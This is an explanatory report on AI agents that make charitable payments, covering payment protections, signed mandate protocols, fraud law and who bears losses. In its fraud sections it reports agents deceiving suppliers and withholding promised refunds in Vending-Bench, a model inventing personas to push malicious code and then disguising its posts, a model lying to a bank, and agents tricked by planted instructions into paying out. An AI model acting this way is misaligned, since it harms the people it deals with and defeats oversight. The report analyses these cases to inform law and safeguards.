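| Payment method | $500 to a food charity | $50 to an animal shelter | $50 to an impostor |
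|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Donor; only $50 of it if the agent had no authority | Donor | Disputed; the issuer for most later charges the donor did not approve |
| US debit card | Donor | Donor | Disputed; the donor can argue that the impostor got the card by fraud |
| UK Direct Debit | Charity, if the bank refunds the donor; otherwise the donor | Donor, who can cancel future payments | Probably the impostor's payment company or bank |
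| Crypto wallet | Donor | Donor | Donor |

The impostor is a harder case for cards because an impostor can take the payment the agent intended to make and then use the card number again. The agent intended to pay $50, though it was mistaken about the recipient, so the bank may treat that charge as authorised. If the impostor takes another $300 the next day, neither the agent nor the donor agreed to that charge.

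A direct debit gives the donor more time. The charity must normally announce the amount and date ten working days before it collects the money, so a donor who reads the notice can cancel. If the agent entered £50 and the charity took £500 by mistake, the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles the donor to a full and immediate refund. The donor's claim is much weaker if the agent entered £500, because neither the charity nor the bank made the error. In that case the bank may well refund the donor and recover the money from the charity, which can then ask the donor to pay it back. Impostors are also less common with direct debits, because an organisation needs a sponsoring bank or a payment company to collect them.

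With crypto, the network checks only that the right key signed the transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that it is uncertain how Regulation E applies to crypto payments, and a legal right to a refund would be of little use against an anonymous impostor. But the donor can prevent the largest loss by putting only $50 a month in a wallet the agent can't refill. The agent can't send $500 if the wallet holds less than that, though strangers may add money to it, as they did with Lobstar Wilde.

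### How a mandate works in Google's protocol

The most detailed attempt to record consent to an agent's payments is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. It sets shared rules for exchanging signed mandates among agents, merchants and payment companies. Google's original design uses three mandates, called the intent, cart and payment mandates.

For the monthly gift, the process would work roughly like this.

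1. The agent turns the donor's sentence into a draft with a purpose, a maximum of $50, any restrictions on the recipient and an expiry date.
2. The donor reads the draft on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on their phone, typically by using a fingerprint. This is the intent mandate.
3. The agent chooses a charity, whose website returns the exact details of the gift with its own signature, so that nobody can change the recipient or amount unnoticed.
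4. If the donor is present, the donor checks those details and signs them too, which creates the cart mandate. If not, the intent mandate stands in for that approval, though the website can insist that the donor come back and confirm.
5. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether a person was present.
6. The bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the donor for further proof. Everyone involved keeps the signed records in case of a dispute.

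The signatures work because changing even one character of a signed record makes the signature invalid. If the agent tries to use a $50 mandate for a $500 gift, the charity's website or the payment company can stop the payment, but only if it checks the mandate and sees the mismatch.

The monthly limit is harder to enforce than the limit on one gift. An agent could exceed it by making ten gifts of $50, each under the maximum. Enforcing it requires a running total across all the charities the agent pays. The donor's bank or wallet can keep that total, but each charity sees only the gifts it receives.

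### The other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), also announced in September 2025, relies less on a signed record of the customer's wishes than AP2 does. The buyer typically confirms a purchase in a chat, and the agent then passes the merchant a restricted payment token. ACP is therefore simpler and suits a buyer who is present and knows what they want. It is less suited to an instruction that an agent must follow for a year, because the token shows what one merchant may charge but not why the agent chose that merchant.

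Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay adapt the existing card system by replacing the card number with a token tied to one agent. The customer can set limits and confirm with a fingerprint or similar check. Visa also has a protocol that lets merchants distinguish recognised agents from other bots. Mastercard registers agents and has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the customer's instructions. All four global card schemes have now launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, and they compete with the technology companies' protocols.

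x402, introduced by the crypto company Coinbase in 2025, is designed for software that pays other software, often a few cents at a time. An agent requests a web page or service, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold the value of a dollar, and sends the request again. The server checks the payment and delivers. Apart from any rules in the wallet, the agent needs nobody's approval, so it could answer an appeal like the one Anna's Archive addressed to AI agents within seconds.

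| Scheme | What restricts the agent | What the recipient or payment firm can check | How a wrong payment comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Terms of the signed mandate | Signatures, terms and whether a person was present | Depends on the payment method |
| ACP | A token for one checkout, with a maximum amount | The token's terms | A refund or the payment method's dispute process |
| Visa and Mastercard | A token tied to the agent, plus the customer's limits | Which agent is paying and for whom | A refund or a card dispute |
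| x402 | The wallet's rules, if it has any | The wallet's signature, the amount and the recipient's address | Only if the recipient returns it |

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose new payment systems such as x402 because they cost less, leaving consumers without the protection of a card. At the rate Every.org's donors pay, the card fee on a $50 gift is $1.40. An agent told to minimise fees could save that by paying in stablecoins, but the donor would lose the chance of a chargeback. A donor who cares about refunds should therefore specify the payment method as well as the amount.

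None of these schemes has settled who pays for an agent's mistake. The payment processor Worldpay says liability among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain was written for purchases by agents, according to a November 2026 guide by Chargeflow, a company that handles chargebacks. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep a signed record of consent for every order an agent places.

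### What a mandate can prove

A valid mandate proves that somebody with the right key approved particular terms and that nobody has altered them since. If the key is on the donor's phone behind a fingerprint check, the mandate is also strong evidence that the donor gave the approval. With the timestamp and receipts, an investigator can reconstruct who approved what, and when. These records are far better evidence than an agent's notes, which have repeatedly been wrong.

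A valid signature can't prove that the donor read the terms or that the agent understood the wish behind them. A donor who says "a food charity" may be picturing a local food bank, while the agent writes "hunger relief" and picks a group that lobbies for farm subsidies. Every signature could be valid even though the donor would never have chosen that group. The software can easily check that a payment of 50 is within a limit of 50, but the agent has to judge whether a charity fits the donor's description.

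A mandate is more reliable if the donor replaces the description with a list of charities. Naming three charities by their tax numbers removes nearly all the ambiguity and would also keep out the animal shelter and most impostors. But the donor then has to choose the charities, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

The legal value of a mandate also depends on the payment method. Under the British regulations, a bank that received a mandate for £50 would struggle to claim that the customer had consented to £500. Under Regulation E, proof that the agent exceeded its limit might not help the consumer, because a consumer who lends someone a card is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given. For an American paying by debit card, the mandate is therefore most useful before the payment, when the bank can use it as a reason to decline.

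### The ActBlue and Trussell gifts

In August 2025, the political technologist Matt Hodges tested a simpler arrangement by asking ChatGPT Agent to give $50 to Sherrod Brown, a Democratic politician, through the fundraising platform ActBlue (Hodges, 2025, *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*). The agent searched for Brown's website, clicked the $50 donation button and began the card payment. When a form required more information about Hodges, the agent handed control back to him and he finished the donation himself.

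Hodges was wary of typing his card number into the agent's browser, so he used a virtual card that expired after a single charge. He asked how he could know that the agent had chosen $50 and not $500, had not set up a recurring gift, and had not followed a malicious page's instruction to fund Brown's opponent. He answered that he had checked before paying. The card would have blocked a second monthly charge, but not a single $500 charge unless it also had an amount limit.

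He suspected that the agent would have completed the donation without him if he had saved his ActBlue login and card, but he did not try it. The instruction and the $50 would have been the same, but the proof of his consent would have been much weaker, with a sentence in a chat and a login he had left open in place of his own confirmation of the payment.

The donor also made the main decisions in the September 2026 donation to Trussell, choosing the amount and giving the bank details. The phrase "made entirely through an AI agent", in Civil Society's report, therefore describes where the donation took place, not who decided on it. The choice of amount and the direct debit instruction are good evidence of consent, and the donor can cancel later payments through the bank.

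GoCardless, the company behind the system, argues in its *AI Adoption Plan* that identity, mandate, consent and revocability separate an agent that acts on someone's behalf from one that acts instead of them. Claire Stanley of the Chartered Institute of Fundraising similarly said of the Trussell gift that donors must understand what they are agreeing to and remain in control. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet while the donor is in the conversation, but much harder to meet months into a standing instruction.

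Commercial systems are following the same pattern. According to *Agentic Donations* (Holt, 2026), donors using the fundraising platform Donorbox confirm the campaign and amount and authorise the transaction before the agent completes it. Donors who don't want the agent to pay can finish the gift themselves. Demand is still small. In a survey Holt cites, only 4.5% of 1,728 donors used AI even to find and research causes.

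### Approving each payment or setting a limit

Having a person approve every payment is the safer choice when payments are rare. A donor who gives once a month needs perhaps ten seconds to check the name and amount, and would almost certainly notice a wrong amount, such as $500, or a wrong recipient, such as an animal shelter. This works badly when an agent makes 200 payments a day, because the person will soon start approving them without reading, as a reporter saw happen at Andon Market.

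Someone who taps "approve" on a $500 gift without reading the request has probably authorised the payment, and the bank has a record of the approval. Approval requests that people routinely ignore therefore leave account holders worse off than having none, because they prevent few mistakes and make the rest harder to dispute.

Preset limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. The FCA favours them, at least as a minimum, and has said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A limit of $50 a month keeps the donor's losses to $600 a year, but the agent could still send all twelve monthly gifts to the wrong charity or to an impostor.

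Where the spending limit is stored matters at least as much as its size. Agents forget some instructions, and strangers can persuade them to ignore others, so the donor should set the limit with the bank or card company and, if possible, prevent the agent from raising it.

Most donors would do best to combine the two, with a monthly limit at the bank and approval only for the first gift to each new recipient. In the Ohio example, the limit would block the $500, and the donor would see the animal shelter's name before any money left the account. The impostor might still get approval by using a food bank's name, so the approval screen should also show the charity's tax number, taken from an official register rather than the donation website. The bank should also message the donor after each payment, because the deadlines for reporting a wrong payment can pass without the agent mentioning it.

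## Fraud by, through and against AI agents

An impostor who copies a food bank's website and collects $50 from a donor's AI agent has committed fraud, even if no human looked at the page. A hospice's agent that asks donors for twelve beds when the hospice needs two makes an equally false claim, but there may be nobody to accuse of fraud. The impostor knew the page was a lie, while everyone at the hospice may have thought the appeal was accurate.

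### The elements of fraud

To win a civil fraud claim, an American donor generally has to prove that somebody made a false statement about a material fact, knew it was false and intended the donor to rely on it. The donor must also have relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The copied website meets the whole test because the impostor knew the page did not belong to the food bank and put it up to attract payments, and the donor paid $50 through the agent.

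A fraud claim fails if any element is missing. The AI Village's false fundraising record was an honest mistake, so nobody had the knowledge that fraud requires. A donor who recognizes that an appeal is fake and gives nothing has neither relied on it nor lost anything.

Prosecutors often don't have to prove that a false statement fooled anyone or caused a loss. The US Supreme Court held in Neder v. United States (1999) that wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to defraud, does not require proof that anyone relied on the deception or suffered a loss. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make a false statement dishonestly in order to gain money or cause someone a loss, even if nobody believes it.

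### Fake charity appeals

The law is clearest when a person instructs an agent to lie. The agent is a tool, and the person is as guilty as if they had typed every message. But the fraud takes much less work, because one agent can answer all the questions about a fake orphanage that once required a room full of callers.

Official figures do not yet show many such cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 662 complaints about charity scams in 2025, with losses of $7.9 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only 19 of the complaints (about 3%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $531,455 (about 7%) of the losses. The average loss was about $28,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $11,500 in the others, but with only 19 complaints, one or two large losses could explain the gap. People aged 60 or over filed 19% of the charity complaints and suffered 44%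 of the losses.

The true share involving AI is probably higher, because victims can report AI only when they notice it. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. However, the FBI's "AI related" label also covers cloned voices and fake videos, so the number of charity scams run by agents could be far below 19. The bureau's comparison with 2023 and 2024 has no figures for either charity scams or AI, so it is impossible to say whether the problem is growing.

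Many victims of charity scams also never find out that they were cheated. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), a paper by American charity regulators, points out that donors often cannot check how a charity spent their money. When they pay for a stranger's vaccination, they don't expect to receive anything themselves, so they have no missing delivery to notice, as they would if they had ordered a phone.

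Impostor scams, in which someone poses as a government agency, a company or another trusted party, are far more common. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than a million reports of them in 2025, with losses totaling $3.5 billion. About four in five people who reported one had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Impostor losses rose by nearly 20%, while losses from all reported fraud rose by about 25%, to $16 billion, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). If AI had made impersonation much more profitable than other frauds, impostor losses would probably have grown faster than the total. But AI may be helping the other frauds too. Some of the growth in impostor reports came from fake texts about unpaid road tolls, which hardly require AI.

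On 20 February 2026, staff of Washington State's attorney general told legislators that scammers could use AI to set up fake charities, open bank accounts and hire lawyers, according to Citizen Portal's *AGO warns AI is making imposter scams and fake charities harder* (2026). The article is an AI-written summary of the hearing and carries a warning that it may contain errors. The staff also reportedly described a British entity, not named in the summary, that was created by AI and dealt with regulators without ever meeting a human. An agent can't open a bank account in its own name, so a scammer's agent would need a stolen identity, a forged one or a willing accomplice.

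Getting official recognition as a charity may be easier. Since 2014 small American organisations have been able to apply for tax exemption on a short form, which an agent could fill in within minutes. Atkins and colleagues cite a government study of organisations approved this way between 2015 and 2019, which found that 26% to 46% did not qualify. The Internal Revenue Service examines fewer than 1% of exempt organisations a year. It is still useful for an agent to check a charity's tax status before giving, but a fraudulent charity could pass the check.

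In Britain, the Fundraising Regulator has warned of "bad actors" who use AI to raise money for criminal purposes and has recommended that charities publish an AI policy, according to Civil Society's *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid ‘bad actor’ fears* (2025). Such a policy helps donors judge a real charity but does little to expose a fake one, because a fake charity can copy it.

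### People who deceive an agent

An agent that controls money is also a target for fraud. In November 2024, anonymous developers launched Freysa, an agent with a crypto wallet and instructions never to release the money in it. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and most of each fee went into the wallet as a prize. The fee started at $10 and rose to more than $400. After 481 failed attempts, a player misled Freysa about what one of its functions did, and it sent the player the whole prize, worth about $47,000.

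This was a game and not a fraud, because the developers had invited people to trick the agent. But it shows the risk of relying on an agent's judgement to protect money, since Freysa refused 99.8% of the messages and still lost everything. A charity whose agent answers a public email address would also face repeated attempts, from people who would not have to pay to make them.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested agents' resistance to manipulation in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents bought meals and home repairs from businesses' agents. Some of the businesses' agents tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false credentials, false claims of popularity and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulators when they encountered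 planted instructions.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, even when no one was trying to deceive them. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. An impostor could exploit this tendency by replying before the real food bank did.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the ranking is a poor guide to today's products. But it shows that models on sale at the same time can differ greatly, and an operator who chooses the cheapest one may not discover the difference until after losing the money.

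A fraudster might argue in court that software cannot be deceived and that no human relied on the lie. Britain's Fraud Act largely rules this out by covering false statements submitted to a device that responds without human intervention. In an American civil case, the account holder could reply that they relied on the statement by using a tool that acted on it. This is a good argument, since otherwise people would lose their protection against liars whenever they delegated a purchase.

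Not every successful request to an agent is fraud, however. Customers who got discounts from Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, often just asked or argued for them, and shoppers are free to haggle. Forging a company document to get free goods is different because it involves deception. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter who did so had permission to test the machine, but a stranger who did the same to a charity shop would have no such permission.

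The Lobstar Wilde transfer is harder to classify. A man asked for about $310 to treat his uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him tokens worth at least $250,000 on paper. If the uncle did not exist, the agent's owner could argue that he would have lost nothing without the lie. The recipient could answer that the lie caused only $310 of the loss and the agent's faulty memory caused the rest. Courts usually limit fraud damages to losses one could reasonably have expected from the lie, which supports the recipient's argument.

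### Agents that deceive without instructions

Some agents lie without being told to. The most extensive evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent starts a vending machine business with $500 and deals with simulated suppliers and customers. The benchmark measures the agent's balance after a simulated year.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. At the end of the year it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, according to the website Claude World. It also won a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy only from that company, when it had been buying from competitors.

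Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the earlier deception in Claude Opus 4.8, although that model still joined price-fixing cartels. The deception returned in Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

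Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deception by models from three companies, not just Claude.

| Model | What it did to suppliers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms | $9,235 |

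Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, which had averaged $11,182, so deception did not guarantee a better result. A charity that told an agent only to maximise donations could still give it similar reasons to deceive. The agent might promise an unhappy donor a refund to end the conversation, then withhold it because paying would reduce the total.

A broken promise counts as a false statement, and so can be fraud, only if the person did not intend to keep it when making it. Opus 4.6 seems to have changed its mind after making the promise, which in a human would usually be a breach of contract or of consumer law. Its remark about refund avoidance came later still, so it is weak evidence of what the agent intended at first.

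Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its findings on the model. The Japanese technology site TechFeed attributes the discrepancy to differences in testing. One could object that lying to a simulated supplier is harmless if the model knows the supplier isn't real, but Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established that models reliably distinguish simulations from reality.

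An incident in July 2026 strengthened his case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The model invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

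AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anybody nor forbidden it to do so. It had also allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are high, but the task was difficult and the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

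The maintainer did not rely on the fake accounts and lost nothing, so a civil fraud claim would fail even if a human had created them. The same tactic would work in fundraising, where a dozen invented donors could vouch for an appeal. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) noted that the lessons matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

An agent can also lie for someone who has made an ordinary request. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, describes an experiment in which the testing company Vals AI had six AI assistants pursue a refund after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. Google's Gemini lied to a bank. If a bank paid out because of such a lie, the customer would benefit from a false claim they never asked anyone to make. Their position would change once they read the agent's message, because they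 would then be choosing to keep the money.

### What a state must prove against a fundraiser

The leading American case on fraudulent fundraising is Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates (2003). Telemarketing Associates raised about $7.1 million for VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, and kept about $6 million under a contract that gave it 85 cents of every dollar. Illinois alleged that its callers told donors a significant share of each dollar would go to VietNow. One donor reported being told that at least 90% went to veterans.

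The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim, because the Supreme Court had struck down limits on fundraisers' fees and rules requiring fundraisers to disclose them. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a state may sue a fundraiser who lies about where the money goes, although neither charging a high fee nor failing to mention it is fraud by itself. The ruling allowed Illinois to pursue its case but did not decide whether the company had committed fraud.

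The Court allowed the claim largely because it was hard to prove. Illinois law required the state to show that the fundraiser knowingly made a false statement about a material fact, intended to mislead donors, and succeeded in misleading them. The state had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Court reasoned that these requirements leave honest fundraisers room to speak, and stressed that a false statement alone does not make a fundraiser liable for fraud.

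That test suits a call centre. A caller who has seen the contract knows the true share, and knows what they are saying when they tell donors that 90% goes to veterans. Their employer is generally liable for fraud they commit as part of the job.

### Whose knowledge counts

With an AI agent, one person can know what the agent said while another knows the facts that make it false. Suppose Grace, the AI fundraiser whose company keeps 15% of each gift to the hospice, tells donors that the hospice gets every penny. The company's accountant knows about the 15% but has never read Grace's messages. The engineer reads the messages but has never seen the contract. The company as a whole has all the facts, but nobody on its staff knows that Grace is telling donors something false.

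Courts have been reluctant to find fraud by combining one person's false statement with another person's knowledge. In the English case Armstrong v Strain (1952), a seller knew that his bungalow had suffered from subsidence. His estate agent, who didn't know this, assured a buyer that building societies would lend on it. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither man had been dishonest. However, someone who deliberately keeps an agent ignorant so that the agent will mislead a buyer does commit fraud. If Grace's company didn't tell her about the fee because she raised more money without knowing about it, this exception would fit well.

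Another approach is to look at what the person who built the software knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The court had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not known of any mistake.

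This works poorly for a language model. The trading program followed fixed rules that its programmer had chosen, but nobody at Anthropic or at Grace's company wrote the sentence about every penny. Developers know that their models sometimes invent facts, but that is different from knowing that a particular statement about a particular hospice is false.

The dissenting judge in *Quoine* would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. In Grace's case, the question would be what a sensible manager would have realised on reading her messages next to the contract. The test is attractive because the answer is obvious, but it would also make companies liable for fraud over things they merely failed to notice. *Madigan* requires much more than a failure to notice.

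A court could instead treat the agent's knowledge as the company's. The law already does this with employees, and a company arguably shouldn't escape a fraud claim by replacing its callers with software. The agent's logs might contain better evidence than a human would leave, such as reasoning in which the agent decides to invent a quote. But the law counts an employee's knowledge because the employee is a person who can be dishonest, and it is far from clear that a model's written reasoning shows what it knows.

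The AISI incident illustrates the difficulty. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the exercise. In them, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The operator's lawyer could cite the model's reasoning as proof of an honest mistake, while the other side could cite its direct answers as proof that it knew the harm would be real.

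Operators cannot protect themselves by refusing to check whether their agents are committing fraud. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects that Grace is lying and deletes her logs unread would probably meet that test, but one who is too busy to read them would not.

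### Recklessness, negligence and consumer protection

If nobody knew that an appeal was false, a regulator or donor has to rely on a rule that requires less than knowledge.

| Legal basis | State of mind required | Main difficulty with an agent's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, as in *Madigan* | Knowledge and intent to mislead | Perhaps no human knew |
| Fraud through recklessness | Serious doubts, or knowing that there was no basis for the claim | An inexperienced operator may have had no doubts |
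| UK Fraud Act | Dishonesty, and knowing that the statement was or might be untrue | A careless operator may not be dishonest |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness | American courts largely confine it to business dealings |
| Consumer protection | Often none | Genuine charities may be exempt, and free speech may limit penalties |

Recklessness is the mental state closest to knowledge. Many American courts treat a statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows they lack the basis they claim for it. Under this rule, an operator who has watched an agent invent donors, as o1 did in the AI Village, and later lets it publish unchecked donor numbers would face a serious risk of liability. A hobbyist running an agent for the first time might honestly assume that it was copying the numbers from the donation page.

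The state would have a good argument that a fundraiser's recklessness is enough, even though *Madigan* speaks of knowing falsehoods. The Court compared its requirements to those for public officials who sue for defamation, and such officials can win by proving reckless disregard for the truth. In that context the speaker must actually have had serious doubts, so the rule would still protect people who were only careless.

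Negligence would cover careless operators, but it doesn't suit donations well. American courts mostly allow claims for negligent misrepresentation when someone supplies false information in the course of business to guide another person's business decisions, and a woman who gives $50 for hospice beds is not making a business decision. A charity would have a much better claim if it bought an agent because the vendor carelessly overstated the agent's accuracy.

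Consumer-protection law is the most promising way to fill the gap. Under the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something material, whatever the speaker knew or intended. The FTC generally has no power over genuine charities, but it can sue sham ones and for-profit fundraising companies. In 2021 the agency and officials from 38 states and the District of Columbia settled with Associated Community Services, a telephone fundraiser they accused of making 1.3 billion deceptive calls. Grace's company could face a similar case if she repeated a single false sentence to enough people.

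State laws can also apply to charities, although they differ on whether intent matters. A charity could challenge a penalty for an innocent mistake by citing *Madigan*, where the Court relied on the need to prove knowledge when it allowed the fraud claim. The challenge would be weaker if the state only ordered the charity to correct the appeal and offer refunds. Such an order lets donors recover money they gave because of a false statement, and honest fundraisers have little to fear from it. Fines are harder to justify when nobody knew or suspected that the statement was false.

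It is much easier to tell whether the hospice knew its appeal was false once someone has complained. If a donor writes to say that the hospice has only two broken beds, and a manager reads the letter but leaves the appeal running, every later request for twelve beds is knowingly false. But the complaint may go to an inbox that only the agent reads, and the agent may thank the donor and continue the appeal. The hospice could then truthfully say that none of its staff knew. To prevent this, the appeal should give an address that a person reads and the agent cannot access.

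## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

An AI agent raises $2,000 for a hospice from 40 donors, who give $50 each. An impostor then emails the agent new bank details in the hospice's name, and the agent sends $1,800 to that account. The impostor owes the money back but has probably emptied the account by the time anyone notices, so the loss falls on people who didn't intend it.

There are reasonable arguments for making the operator, the developer or the companies that moved the money pay. American and English law mostly puts the loss on the operator if the operator was holding the money. Donors can rarely sue the developer, mainly because courts are reluctant to award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

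### The operator and its tool

The argument for making the operator pay has three premises.

1. People who use a tool for their own purposes answer for what it does.
2. In law, an AI agent is a tool.
3. The operator started this agent, gave it a goal and gave it access to the money.

The claim that an AI agent is a tool comes from agency law, the rules on when one person can act for another. Under those rules, an agent must be a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. A company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the human agent who made it had no authority to do so. That defence is much harder to use when the company's own software made the contract.

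The first premise is the weak one, because people don't have to pay for every loss their tools cause. If a driver's brakes fail a week after a garage serviced them and she hits a cyclist, she generally owes the cyclist nothing, even though the car was her tool. If the agent is a tool, then the $1,800 payment was the operator's act, but that doesn't show the operator did anything wrong.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the plaintiff's injury, according to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill on AI. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one in fifty emails announcing new bank details comes from an impostor, the expected loss on an $1,800 payment is $36,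 and phoning the hospice costs far less. An operator who let the agent change the payee without a phone call was probably careless, so in practice the objection will excuse few operators.

The law is stricter with employers. Under vicarious liability, they pay for torts (civil wrongs) that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised the employees carefully. If a clerk had carelessly sent the $1,800, the employer would be liable however well it had trained the clerk. It seems odd that the employer should owe less after replacing the clerk with software.

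The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and software has no legal duty to breach. A court could ask instead whether a human clerk who did what the agent did would have been careless. The institute warns that this approach may hide important differences between people and AI systems. An agent might process a thousand invoices without an error and then believe an email that would not have fooled any clerk, and it is hard to say how careful a clerk with that record would be.

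Vicarious liability applies as usual when a human employee made the mistake. If an engineer removed the agent's payment limit because the limit kept producing error messages, the engineer may have been negligent, and if so, the employer would be liable for that negligence.

The operator can be held liable more directly for donated money, because it generally holds that money on trust. A trustee who pays the wrong person traditionally has to replace the money, even after an honest mistake. An English court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably. But in Santander v RA Legal Solicitors (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to excuse a law firm that had paid a mortgage lender's money to fraudsters who pretended to act for a house seller. The firm was honest but had been careless about the transaction. An operator who gave an AI agent the power to pay anyone who emailed it would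 also struggle to be excused.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The real policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a refund.

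In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

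The decision is famous but has little authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. The reasoning is weakest on the standard of care. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not explain what the airline should have done. If a single wrong answer proves carelessness, operators are liable for every error, a far stricter standard than ordinary negligence.

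A donor would also find it harder to use the decision than a customer. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and someone who gives $50 to a hospice isn't buying anything. Moffatt had also relied on an inaccurate answer from the chatbot. In the hospice case, the appeal was true, and the donors lost their money through a payment they knew nothing about.

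### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

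California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is narrow because it removes one defence and gives nobody a new right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis starts from the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the defendant failed to take such care. Defendants can also argue that they did not cause the loss, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

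The operator of the hospice appeal therefore couldn't argue that the agent chose the payee by itself. They could still argue that the forged email would have fooled anyone, or that the model had an unforeseeable flaw. The second argument weakens with each well-known mistake. After an agent publicly gave a stranger 52 million tokens, few operators can plausibly claim they never imagined an agent sending money to the wrong person.

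### When the only loss is money

In 1969 workmen carelessly cut a cable and stopped the power to an English steel factory for more than 14 hours. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), the Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. The factory could not recover £1,767 in profit on four more batches it would have made during the power cut. The workmen's carelessness caused all these losses, but the £1,767 did not result from damage to the factory's property.

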